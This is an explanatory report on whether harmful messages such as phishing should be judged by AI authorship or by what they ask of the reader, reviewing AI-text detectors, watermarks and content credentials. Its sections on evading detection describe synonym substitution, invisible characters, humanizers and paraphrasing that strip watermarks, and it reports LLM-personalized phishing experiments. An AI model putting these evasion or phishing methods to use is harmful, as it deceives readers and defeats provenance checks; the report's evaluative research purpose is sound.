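# Should harmful content be judged by who wrote it or by what it asks of the reader?

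## What are the two ways of judging a message?

Email providers, social media platforms, AI companies and lawmakers have to decide which messages to block, label or leave alone. Some of their rules apply an *authorship test*, which treats content differently if an AI system, rather than a person, produced the words, image or sound. Other rules apply a *request test*, which treats content differently because of the action it asks the reader to take, such as paying an invoice or typing in a password. The two tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same message.

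The difference is easiest to see in phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into clicking, paying, logging in or disclosing something. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on phishing written with large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), begins with this example: "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes."

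They divide such messages into four parts. The pretext is the invented situation and identity, here a suspended account and a company called "Paypall". The second part is the action the attacker wants, here verifying the account. The cues are details that press the reader to comply, such as the thirty-minute deadline. The last part, usually a link or an attachment, makes the action possible. The one-line example omits this part, but a real attacker would have to include it, since the reader would otherwise have nowhere to type the password.

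The same parts appear in official warnings. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reproduces a real email saying that an account is on hold because of a billing problem, with a link for updating payment details. Military Consumer, a US government site, describes a message saying that a streaming account is about to be suspended unless the customer responds quickly, again with a link that will supposedly fix the problem.

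An authorship test uses none of the four parts. Authorship detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, rely largely on style. Chen and colleagues list sparser punctuation and fewer spelling and grammar mistakes among the traits of AI-written phishing that detectors can pick up. The pretext, action, deadline and link will be the same whether a scammer types the suspension notice by hand or has a chatbot write it. If the chatbot corrects "Paypall" to "PayPal", the style changes and the message becomes more convincing, but a reader who complies still gives a thief their password.

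Chen and colleagues observe that many user studies test only whether participants can spot AI authorship or recognise phishing. People, like software, may recognise that a machine wrote a message without recognising that it is meant to deceive. Even those who recognise phishing sometimes click anyway, which is a problem for any test that only produces a warning.

*How Do I Tell If an Email Was Written by AI?*, a computer-help column from Ask Leo!, states the request test plainly: "Judge it by what it asks you to do." The FTC gives a stricter version for one kind of request, telling consumers that legitimate companies do not email or text a link for updating payment information. A reader can apply that rule without knowing who or what wrote the message.

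### Author and effect

Who wrote a message and what it does to the reader are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A colleague's note moving a meeting to Thursday | An account-suspension scam that a thief typed by hand |
| **AI wrote it** | A tenant's letter to the landlord, which a chatbot drafted because the tenant is not fluent in the language | The same account-suspension scam, drafted by a chatbot |

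An authorship test separates the rows, but a phishing filter has to separate the columns. The ethics statement of *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of AI-written social media posts, covers cases like the tenant's letter. It says that generating text with AI is not in itself a problem that platforms need to monitor closely, and that it helps people who are not proficient in the language they have to write in. The study recommends starting from a particular harm, such as academic fraud or astroturfing (faked grassroots support), and treating the detection of AI text as one piece of evidence about it. Similarly, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, says that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful and that authentic content can still harm or mislead.

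Scammers who start using AI may change who writes their messages without changing what the messages ask of the reader. In a Columbia Engineering report on a study of malicious email by Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, the lead author says attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar rather than to change their strategies.

AI also helps attackers personalize their emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 7,700 participants. They searched the web for each participant's email address, collected the personal information they found, and had a language model write an email to match. These emails drew almost three times the click rate of generic phishing, whether humans or language models had written the generic emails. The personal detail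 therefore seems to explain the higher click rate more than machine authorship does, but AI kept the cost of adding that detail minimal.

It can be hard to tell from the text alone which column a message belongs in. Ask Leo! prints an email that the chatbot Claude wrote to "Sally", an unemployed retail worker, about a work-from-home technical support job. The email is warm, treats retail experience as a qualification, and asks only for a reply. An honest recruiter could send it, but so could a fraudster who plans to ask for Sally's bank details in the third message. A request test applied to this email alone gives almost no reason to object to it. An authorship test correctly identifies it as AI-written, but Sally still wouldn't know whether the sender is honest.

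### Three facts that "provenance" runs together

Discussions of authorship often use the word *provenance*, but in different senses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a set of proposals to NIST, defines it as whether AI or a human generated the content. NIST defines it more broadly, as the source of the content and the history of changes to it. In this report, provenance means where content came from in general, including machine authorship, the sender's identity and the record of edits, any of which can be known without the others.

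Much text mixes human and machine writing, so whether a machine wrote it often has no yes-or-no answer. For example, a person might draft a paragraph, have a chatbot tighten it, and then put two sentences back. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, point out that researchers who build detectors define "AI-generated text" differently, sometimes without stating their definition, and don't share an understanding of which uses are harmful. They collected texts that people and machines had written together, along with the full history of edits and exchanges with the AI. Detectors often performed well under one definition but not across the range of definitions.

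Email has a dedicated check for the sender's identity, and *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current standard. The receiving system reads the domain in the "From" line, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. It then looks for a domain authenticated by either of two older checks, SPF or DKIM, and compares it with the one in the "From" line. The two must be identical or belong to the same organisation, depending on the domain owner's policy.

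A DMARC pass therefore means that the domain's owner authorised its use for this message. It is not a judgement of the message or the owner, and Herr and Levine state that a pass alone does not make delivery safe or desirable. The standard does not cover content analysis, lookalike domains or misleading display names, so a thief who registers a domain spelled "paypall" can authorise mail from it and pass. A pass also does not show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text.

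The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard for content credentials, which are cryptographically signed records, attached to a file, of how it was made and edited. A credential can list when and where a photograph was created, what changes were made with which tools, and whether AI was used. The core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to extensions. C2PA says explicitly that provenance information alone cannot show whether the content is true.

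A message from a hijacked mailbox can do harm even when all three of these facts are in order. Suppose a thief gets into a payroll clerk's account and emails the finance department, asking it to send next month's salaries to a new bank. A human wrote the email, the domain is genuine, and nobody altered the text on the way, but the salaries still go to the thief.

### What a rule about content can look at

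Rules that ignore authorship use different criteria. The criterion may be the request itself, as in the FTC's advice on payment links. It may be the *manipulation tactic*, the way a message presses the reader to comply, for instance with false urgency or borrowed authority. Or it may be an estimate of the likely harm.

In everyday mail, pressure and harm don't always occur together. A dentist's reminder to confirm within 24 hours or lose the appointment sets a deadline, as the "Paypall" message does, but it is harmless. Chen and colleagues caution that such persuasive features also appear in benign content and do not directly indicate malicious intent. The job email to Sally applies no pressure and might still be the start of a fraud. Harm is what people care about, but it depends on facts outside the text. The same notice of a supplier's new bank details can be routine or a theft, depending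 on whether the supplier sent it. Provenance matters here because the judgement depends on who sent the message, not on whether a machine wrote it.

Disinformation researchers made a similar distinction before chatbots were widespread. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019) separated three features of "viral deception". Brookings, a US think tank, summarises them as manipulative actors who clearly intend to disrupt, the deceptive techniques those actors use, and content that hurts or undermines people or organisations. An "actor" in this scheme is someone with a purpose, whereas an authorship test in the present sense identifies a writing tool, which the honest tenant and the thief may both be using.

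### Where a filter can sit

NIST describes synthetic content as moving from creation through publication to consumption. For a written message, this gives three places to intervene: the company whose model writes the text, the mail gateway or platform that delivers it, and the reader.

The evidence available depends on where a message is checked. The AI company can see the user's instructions and the whole conversation, so it may learn that a customer wants a fake suspension notice before the notice exists. It also knows that its own model produced the text, without guessing from the style. But it can monitor only its own service, which an attacker can avoid by running a model on private hardware. A mail gateway can examine the finished message, its links and the result of the sender check, whoever or whatever wrote the text. It has no access to the instructions behind the text, and Chen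 and colleagues note that filters placed this late cannot rely on them.

The reader has information that neither company has in full. The FTC tells people who receive a message with a link or attachment to ask whether they have an account with the company or know the sender. If they do, it advises them to get in touch through a phone number or website they already know is real, not the one in the message. The agency also notes that spam filters might block many phishing emails, but scammers are always trying to get round them, so some will reach the reader.

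Research on defences against AI-written phishing has focused mostly on the generated text. Of the 18 defences that Chen and colleagues catalogue, 15 work at least partly on text after a model has generated it, three work at least partly on the instructions given to the model, and one explicitly models how susceptible the individual reader is.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can go wrong by stopping an innocent message or by letting a harmful one through. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that the filter flags. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of target items that it flags. The *false-negative rate* is one minus the detection rate.

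Suppose a gateway receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them phishing and 950 ordinary. Its filter flags 45 of the phishing messages and 19 of the ordinary ones. The detection rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. But 19 of the 64 flagged messages, about 30%, are ordinary. That share rises as phishing becomes rarer. With only 10 phishing messages in the 1,000 and the same two rates, the filter would flag 9 of them and about 20 ordinary messages, so most of the flagged messages would be ordinary.

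Both rates also depend on what counts as the target. If, hypothetically, AI wrote 30 of the 50 phishing messages in the first batch and 300 of the 950 ordinary ones, a perfect authorship detector would flag exactly those 330 messages. With AI-written text as the target, its detection rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero. With phishing as the target, the same flags give a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of about 32%. Improving the detector could not change the second pair of figures, because they depend only on how many of the phishing and ordinary messages AI wrote.

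## How reliably can software tell AI writing from human writing?

An authorship detector normally relies only on a text's style, unless the company behind the model has hidden a watermark in its output. The detector produces a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-written text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

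### Two ways to score a text

One method measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word is and then picking one, usually a likely one. A detector can run the same estimates over a finished text. After "Your account has been", a model would give "suspended" a high probability and "marinated" a tiny one. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of each word that actually appears, given the words before it, and averages over all *n* words:

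*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word *i* | all earlier words)

Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is *e* to the power −*L*. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 5, the perplexity would be 5; at 1 in 50, it would be 50. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, because people choose improbable words more often.

Some texts have high perplexity because of their subject. A recipe in the form of a legal contract would be hard to predict even if a chatbot wrote it. A detector called Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related models. It compares how unpredictable the text is to one model with how unpredictable the second model's predictions are to the first. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, estimates how much less probable a text would become if a few words changed. A model's own output tends to be more probable than slightly altered versions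 of it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports a long series of tests on nine detectors, including these two.

The other method is to train a classifier. Developers collect texts labelled "human" or "AI" and train a neural network to predict the label, without specifying which features matter. The *Pangram Text Technical Report* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the detection company Pangram does this. After a first round of training, the company searches for examples that are hard for the network to classify and adds increasingly difficult ones to the training set. It reports that repeated rounds push the false-positive rate towards zero.

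According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, Pangram's competitor Originality.ai also uses a trained classifier, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much a text's predictability varies.

### The failures of 2023

Early detectors had a deservedly poor reputation. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023 and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable", as quoted by Indicator, a publication about online deception. The same year, Krishna and colleagues found that detectors largely stopped working once a paraphrasing program had reworded the AI text.

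The most influential result comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Shill and Nandi, the detectors wrongly flagged over 60% of them as AI-written. Predictability scoring may explain this, because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions, which give their prose low perplexity even without AI.

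### How far commercial detectors have come

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: product and restaurant reviews, blogs, news articles, résumés and excerpts from novels. They had each of four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to every passage, with similar substance and length but different wording. Three commercial detectors and one open-source classifier then scored both the human and the AI passages. The error rates below use a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each range covers the four models.

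| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The open-source classifier was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and labeled nearly everything as AI-written. People who know detectors only from tools like this have good reason to distrust them, but their experience doesn't apply to the commercial products.

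Originality.ai ranked the texts well, but a threshold of 0.5 made it miss more AI text than it needed to. When Jabarian and Imas instead gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5%. For Pangram, the best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school or mail provider can't easily find its own best thresholds, since it would need a large set of its own texts whose authorship it already knew.

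GPTZero objects on its *AI Research* page that the researchers used the wrong field of its output as the probability of AI authorship. The company's own rerun gives GPTZero an accuracy of 99.5%, Pangram 99.1% and Originality.ai 85%. That rerun deserves some suspicion because it ranks the company's own product first, but the original figures do contain an oddity that fits the complaint. GPTZero's false-positive rate was identical at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, as though nearly all its scores were at one end of the scale or the other. The dispute is over fractions of a percentage point at the top of the ranking and does not affect the general finding.

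Epoch AI ran a harder test with newer models in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages for every writer. For the first, the model saw five of the writer's passages and wrote a new one in the same style. For the second, it received only a short request on the same topic, with no writer to imitate.

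| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientific prose missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Scientific prose accounts for most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses. In other kinds of writing, Pangram missed 5 of 198 imitations and GPTZero missed 8. The worst case was Gemini imitating scientists, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. One plausible cause is that scientific papers follow conventions so closely that human and machine versions have less room to differ.

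By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more here because each author supplied five passages. The rate appears much lower in larger samples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4, the company's newer model, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which any flag would almost certainly be a mistake. At that rate, a provider that scanned a million human-written pages would wrongly flag about 100.

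A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely gave these essays an "AI" verdict, but their false-positive rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. Combining that change with looser confidence settings raised GPTZero's rate tenfold. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a person submits. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of essays, and its errors were independent, an honest applicant with four essays would have about a 2% chance of at least one flag.

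### General-purpose models as detectors

Chatbots have recently become much better at telling whether AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access or reference texts, and asked for the main clues, the reasoning and then a verdict. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was correct 94% of the time.

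On the full collection of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, and the company supplied credits for the study, but the finding that general-purpose models match its product does not favor the company. The general-purpose models are also cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

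Public test collections may have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues added newer material. On 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also tested 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. The models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these articles, and classified as AI-written 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so this part of the test can measure only agreement with Pangram.

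### Non-native writers and AI editing

Vendors have worked to reduce the bias that Liang and colleagues found. Pangram reports no false positives on their TOEFL essays, and says GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1% for its own detector, with 6.6% of the set misclassified as "possible AI content". Pangram also compared itself with Turnitin, a service that universities use to check student work, on texts of at least 300 words. Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of the texts by second-language writers and 1.3% of those by native speakers, while Pangram wrongly flagged 0.02% of the former and none of the latter.

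These are one vendor's figures, and developers have had the TOEFL essays to test against since 2023. Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in a May 2026 release, which implies that some remained until then. But the change is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and one of Desai and colleagues' examples even shows the reverse of the old bias, with unidiomatic English counting as evidence of a human writer. A person had retold a story that a model invented, and Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a human partly because of the phrase "mistook greatness with size".

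*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 detected 71% of machine text on a benchmark of languages other than English, well below its detection rate in English.

Second-language writers now face a different risk. They have more reason than most to ask a chatbot to correct their grammar, and detectors can flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had AI lightly edit abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram flagged in their original form. After the edits, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, though some of those writers may already have used AI.

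Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the detector is supposed to find, a problem of definition that Dycke and colleagues raised. AI edited the text, but people did the research and developed most of the argument, and many universities and journals allow such editing. Desai and colleagues faced the same problem. Their benchmarks count any human text passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a threshold of editing, so Desai's team left Pangram out of that comparison. The best general-purpose models matched the benchmark's label on roughly 80% of these texts.

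### What happens when somebody alters the text

So far the AI texts have mostly come straight from the model. People can alter them to avoid detection, and researchers usually measure the effect by altering AI texts and comparing their scores with those of unaltered human texts. Shill and Nandi argue that this test is incomplete because human texts also go through grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools and reformatting.

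The researchers took 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from a public collection and applied eleven alterations to both groups. Some alterations changed the wording by paraphrasing whole passages or substituting synonyms. Others changed only the characters, for example by adding invisible ones or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The researchers then repeated the study on a second collection. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and kept that threshold throughout.

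Their main measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The usual test applies an alteration *a* only to the machine texts *M*, then compares the scores of the original human texts *H* with those of the altered machine texts *Mₐ*. The two-sided test also applies *a* to the human texts, and compares *Hₐ* with *Mₐ*.

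Adding invisible characters to the AI texts raised AUROC from 0.75 to almost 1.00 for a detector that uses only average log-probability. When the human texts also contained these characters, AUROC was 0.58. The detector was responding to the characters, and it flagged 98% of the altered human texts, while Binoculars flagged 62%. Across both collections, detection seemed to improve for 39 combinations of detector and alteration in the one-sided test, but none of these improvements remained significant in the two-sided test.

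Fast-DetectGPT separated clean texts more accurately when it ran on a larger pair of models, but it then flagged 99.9% of the human texts with invisible characters as AI-written, compared with 2% on a smaller model. These characters broke up practically every sequence of three letters. Text copied from a web page might contain only a few, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary copying and pasting.

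Paraphrasing hid AI text less well than the 2023 work suggested. Shill and Nandi ran AI texts once through the same paraphrasing program that Krishna and colleagues used, and the share that Binoculars detected fell only from 74% to 68%. The program is itself a language model and leaves its own traces. For the same reason, Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts that had gone through it, and one could argue that those flags were correct, since a language model had produced the wording.

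Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced detection far more than paraphrasing did. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%, even though the altered texts stayed closer in meaning to the originals. Machine text consists largely of high-probability words, so replacing some of them with less likely ones removes much of the predictability that the score measures. The scores of human texts shifted in the same direction, but less than half as far.

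Suppose, then, that Binoculars screens 10,000 messages, of which AI wrote 2,000 and people wrote 8,000. Applying Shill and Nandi's rates gives these results:

| What happened to the messages | AI messages caught (of 2,000) | People wrongly flagged (of 8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,480 | 80 |
| AI messages paraphrased | 1,360 | 80 |
| Synonyms substituted in AI messages | 600 | 80 |
| Invisible characters added to all messages | 1,600 | 4,960 |
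| Invisible characters added to all, then removed | 1,480 | 80 |

When AI messages are unaltered, the detector wrongly flags 80 people, who make up about 5% of its 1,560 flags. After word substitution, it misses 1,400 AI messages, which is most of them. It still flags the same 80 people, who now make up about 12% of its 680 flags.

The study's most practical finding, reflected in the last row, is that simple cleaning can counter invisible characters and lookalike letters. The cleaning removes invisible characters, collapses extra spaces and turns lookalike letters back into ordinary ones. It restored every detector to its original performance on texts with invisible characters, and recovered at least 86% of the original detection on texts with lookalike letters. More aggressive cleaning, with a much larger table of lookalikes, caused four of the nine detectors to flag more unaltered human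 texts. Cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions, because the substituted words are valid words.

Shill and Nandi tested nine public detectors on texts from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't transfer directly to Pangram or GPTZero. Swapping in synonyms only slightly reduced the two trained classifiers' ability to rank AI texts above human ones, but those classifiers had caught only about a quarter of the AI texts before the swaps. Detection often depended more on which model wrote the text than on any attempt to disguise it. The detector Binoculars separated ChatGPT's output from human writing perfectly, but did worse than chance on text from one setting of MPT, an older open model.

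Rewriting tools built to evade detection defeat most of the detectors researchers have tried them on. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) reports a method that got past every detector it was tested against.

Evidence conflicts on how well commercial detectors catch AI text that has been through a "humanizer", a product that promises to make it pass as human. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through one, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. But in Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram detected fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites after humanizing. Pangram claims that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). The studies used different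 texts and different versions of the software, and Karr and colleagues worked with scientific abstracts, the kind of prose that gave detectors the most trouble in Epoch AI's test. A detection rate measured against current humanizers is probably a poor guide to how well a detector will do against a new one, or after an update.

Indicator audited Pangram in 2026 by looking for weaknesses and then exploiting them. The tool tended to mistake AI text for human writing if the text rhymed or repeated itself, and 86% of 588 samples designed around this weakness passed as human. That figure is not a miss rate for AI text in general, and rhyme would probably make a fraudulent invoice less convincing. The auditor was fairly impressed by how well Pangram held up, but worried that people treat its verdict as final when it should be one part of an investigation.

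### Short messages

Most of these results come from passages of several hundred words. Scam texts, chat messages and social media posts are often much shorter, which gives any detector less to measure. Indicator found that slightly reordering the words in a short passage could reverse Pangram's classification.

Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words. For restaurant reviews, the false-positive rate reached 2.5% with Pangram and 3.3% with GPTZero. GPTZero missed 10% to 17% of the short reviews and blog posts that Claude Opus 4 wrote, while Pangram missed almost none. Both missed more of the short news items by the same model (44% and 22%), but every figure for news is a multiple of one ninth, so those rates probably come from nine passages. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts.

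On short texts, detectors can miss more AI writing or wrongly flag more human writing. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate dropped from 72% to 32%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. The detection rate of RADAR, one of the trained classifiers, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length, so the problem isn't inevitable, but a detector's results on essays are a poor guide to its results on text messages.

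One solution is for the detector not to judge short texts. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) set a minimum input of 75 words for the version described in *Pangram 3.1*. The "Paypall" suspension notice, at twelve words, falls below that minimum.

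## Do watermarks and signed records settle who made something?

An authorship detector has to rely on style because ordinary text contains no record of who wrote it. Companies can add such a record. A *watermark* is a statistical or hidden signal that an AI system puts into content while generating it, and content credentials attach a signed history to the file. Either can provide evidence of origin that style cannot, as long as somebody added it and it survives until somebody checks.

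### How a text watermark works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed marking text by slightly biasing the choice of each token. Before the model picks a token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model picks as usual. Readers don't notice the watermark because the lists change at every step and both are full of ordinary words.

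Anyone with the key can later recreate the lists, without running the model, and count the green tokens in a text. A person writing without the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The checker measures how far the count exceeds that:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text would have about γ*T* green tokens by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

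With γ = 0.5, three marked texts might score as follows:

| Text | Green tokens | Calculation | *z* | Unmarked texts scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as generated | 130 (65%) | 30 / 7.07 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 200 tokens, after rewriting | 108 (54%) | 8 / 7.07 | 1.1 | 1 in 8 |
| 25 tokens, as generated | 16.25 on average (65%) | 3.75 / 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |

Rewriting replaced enough green tokens to bring their share in the second text close to chance. The third text is unedited and has the same share of green tokens as the first, but it is too short to give a clear result. At 65% green, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

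Many scam messages are much shorter than that. Even if every token were green, a text would need 16 tokens to reach the threshold, and the "Paypall" suspension notice has only about 16. The law firm Freshfields reports that the EU's final code of practice on marking requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Under that rule, a provider doesn't have to watermark a scam text message even if its own model wrote it.

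Predictable wording weakens the mark too. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list "Obama" is on, so that token carries hardly any signal. In a test on 200-token news-style texts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4%. The misses were mostly passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating memorised text. Account notices use stock phrases, so they probably carry a weaker mark than a news story of the same length.

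### Watermarks in commercial chatbots

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. In their illustration, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities. A key and the last few tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each of three rounds. In each round, candidates are paired and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties broken at random. The winner becomes the next token. A checker with the key averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and marked text averages higher than unmarked text.

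Google compared the ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the SynthID-Text watermark and some without. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, so the watermark doesn't seem to make responses worse for users. But how well it works depends on the length of the text and on how much choice the model has in picking each token. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less room for a watermark.

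Other companies have followed, in response to EU rules. In August 2026, Anthropic began marking Claude's text and images worldwide (The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*), for models released on or after 2 August (InfoQ, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, with an opt-in for developers (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

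Checking for a watermark is harder to arrange than adding one. Green-list schemes use the same key to insert the watermark and detect it, as *VOW* (2026) explains. A company that publishes its key makes checking easy, but also shows forgers and evaders which tokens are green. If it keeps the key secret, outsiders have to send it their text, which is unsuitable for private email. *VOW* proposes a cryptographic protocol for running the check privately. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first, so ordinary mail filters can't yet rely on it.

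### How easily the mark comes off

Changing individual words is an inefficient way to remove a watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in an all-green text of 1,000, the text would still score at least 6.3. Paraphrasing works much better because it replaces most of the token sequence at once.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, watermarked 30 texts with each of three schemes, including the green-list method and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They then had a small language model paraphrase the texts and kept only paraphrases close in meaning to the original. Of the 200 paraphrases of texts in which the checkers had detected a watermark, 199 lost it.

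Even before any paraphrasing, the checkers had detected only 17% to 30% of the marked texts, far below Kirchenbauer's 98.4%. The models and settings were different, and the newer models may have had fewer plausible words to choose from. With so few texts and no access to Google's production system, these figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini's mark is detectable. The effect of paraphrasing is better established. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger study of ten watermarking methods, in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every method's rate below 30%.

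Image and sound watermarks appear sturdier. Google's SynthID for media alters the pixels or the sound frequencies, so the mark remains after a screenshot or a re-save. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that in Google's own test, a version for partner companies had a detection rate of 99.72% under the worst alterations tried, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector opened to the public in October 2026 and accepts images, video and audio. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, adds that Apple will join them.

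### How content credentials work

Unlike watermarks, content credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, can describe human work as well as AI output. When a photographer takes a press photo, for example, the camera computes a digital fingerprint of the image and records when, where and with what device it was taken. The camera then signs both with a private key. If an editor crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds its own signed entry. The signer is normally the device or program, not the photographer, and the certificate it uses identifies the company behind it.

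A reader can check the file with a tool such as the free Content Credentials Verify site, which recomputes the fingerprint, tests the signature and examines the certificate. If someone has altered the image since the last entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that attaches these credentials to its images. Adobe's editing programs can also attach them, and several image generators add them to their output.

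A signed record is stored alongside the picture and is easy to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or uploading it to most websites removes the record. The resulting file looks exactly like one that never had a record.

### How often platforms show the marks

Auditors test platforms by posting AI-generated files and counting how many get a label. In Indicator's first audit in 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%). Results were better but uneven in two 2026 audits. Indicator repeated its test in March with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026), though some platforms could not accept all of them.

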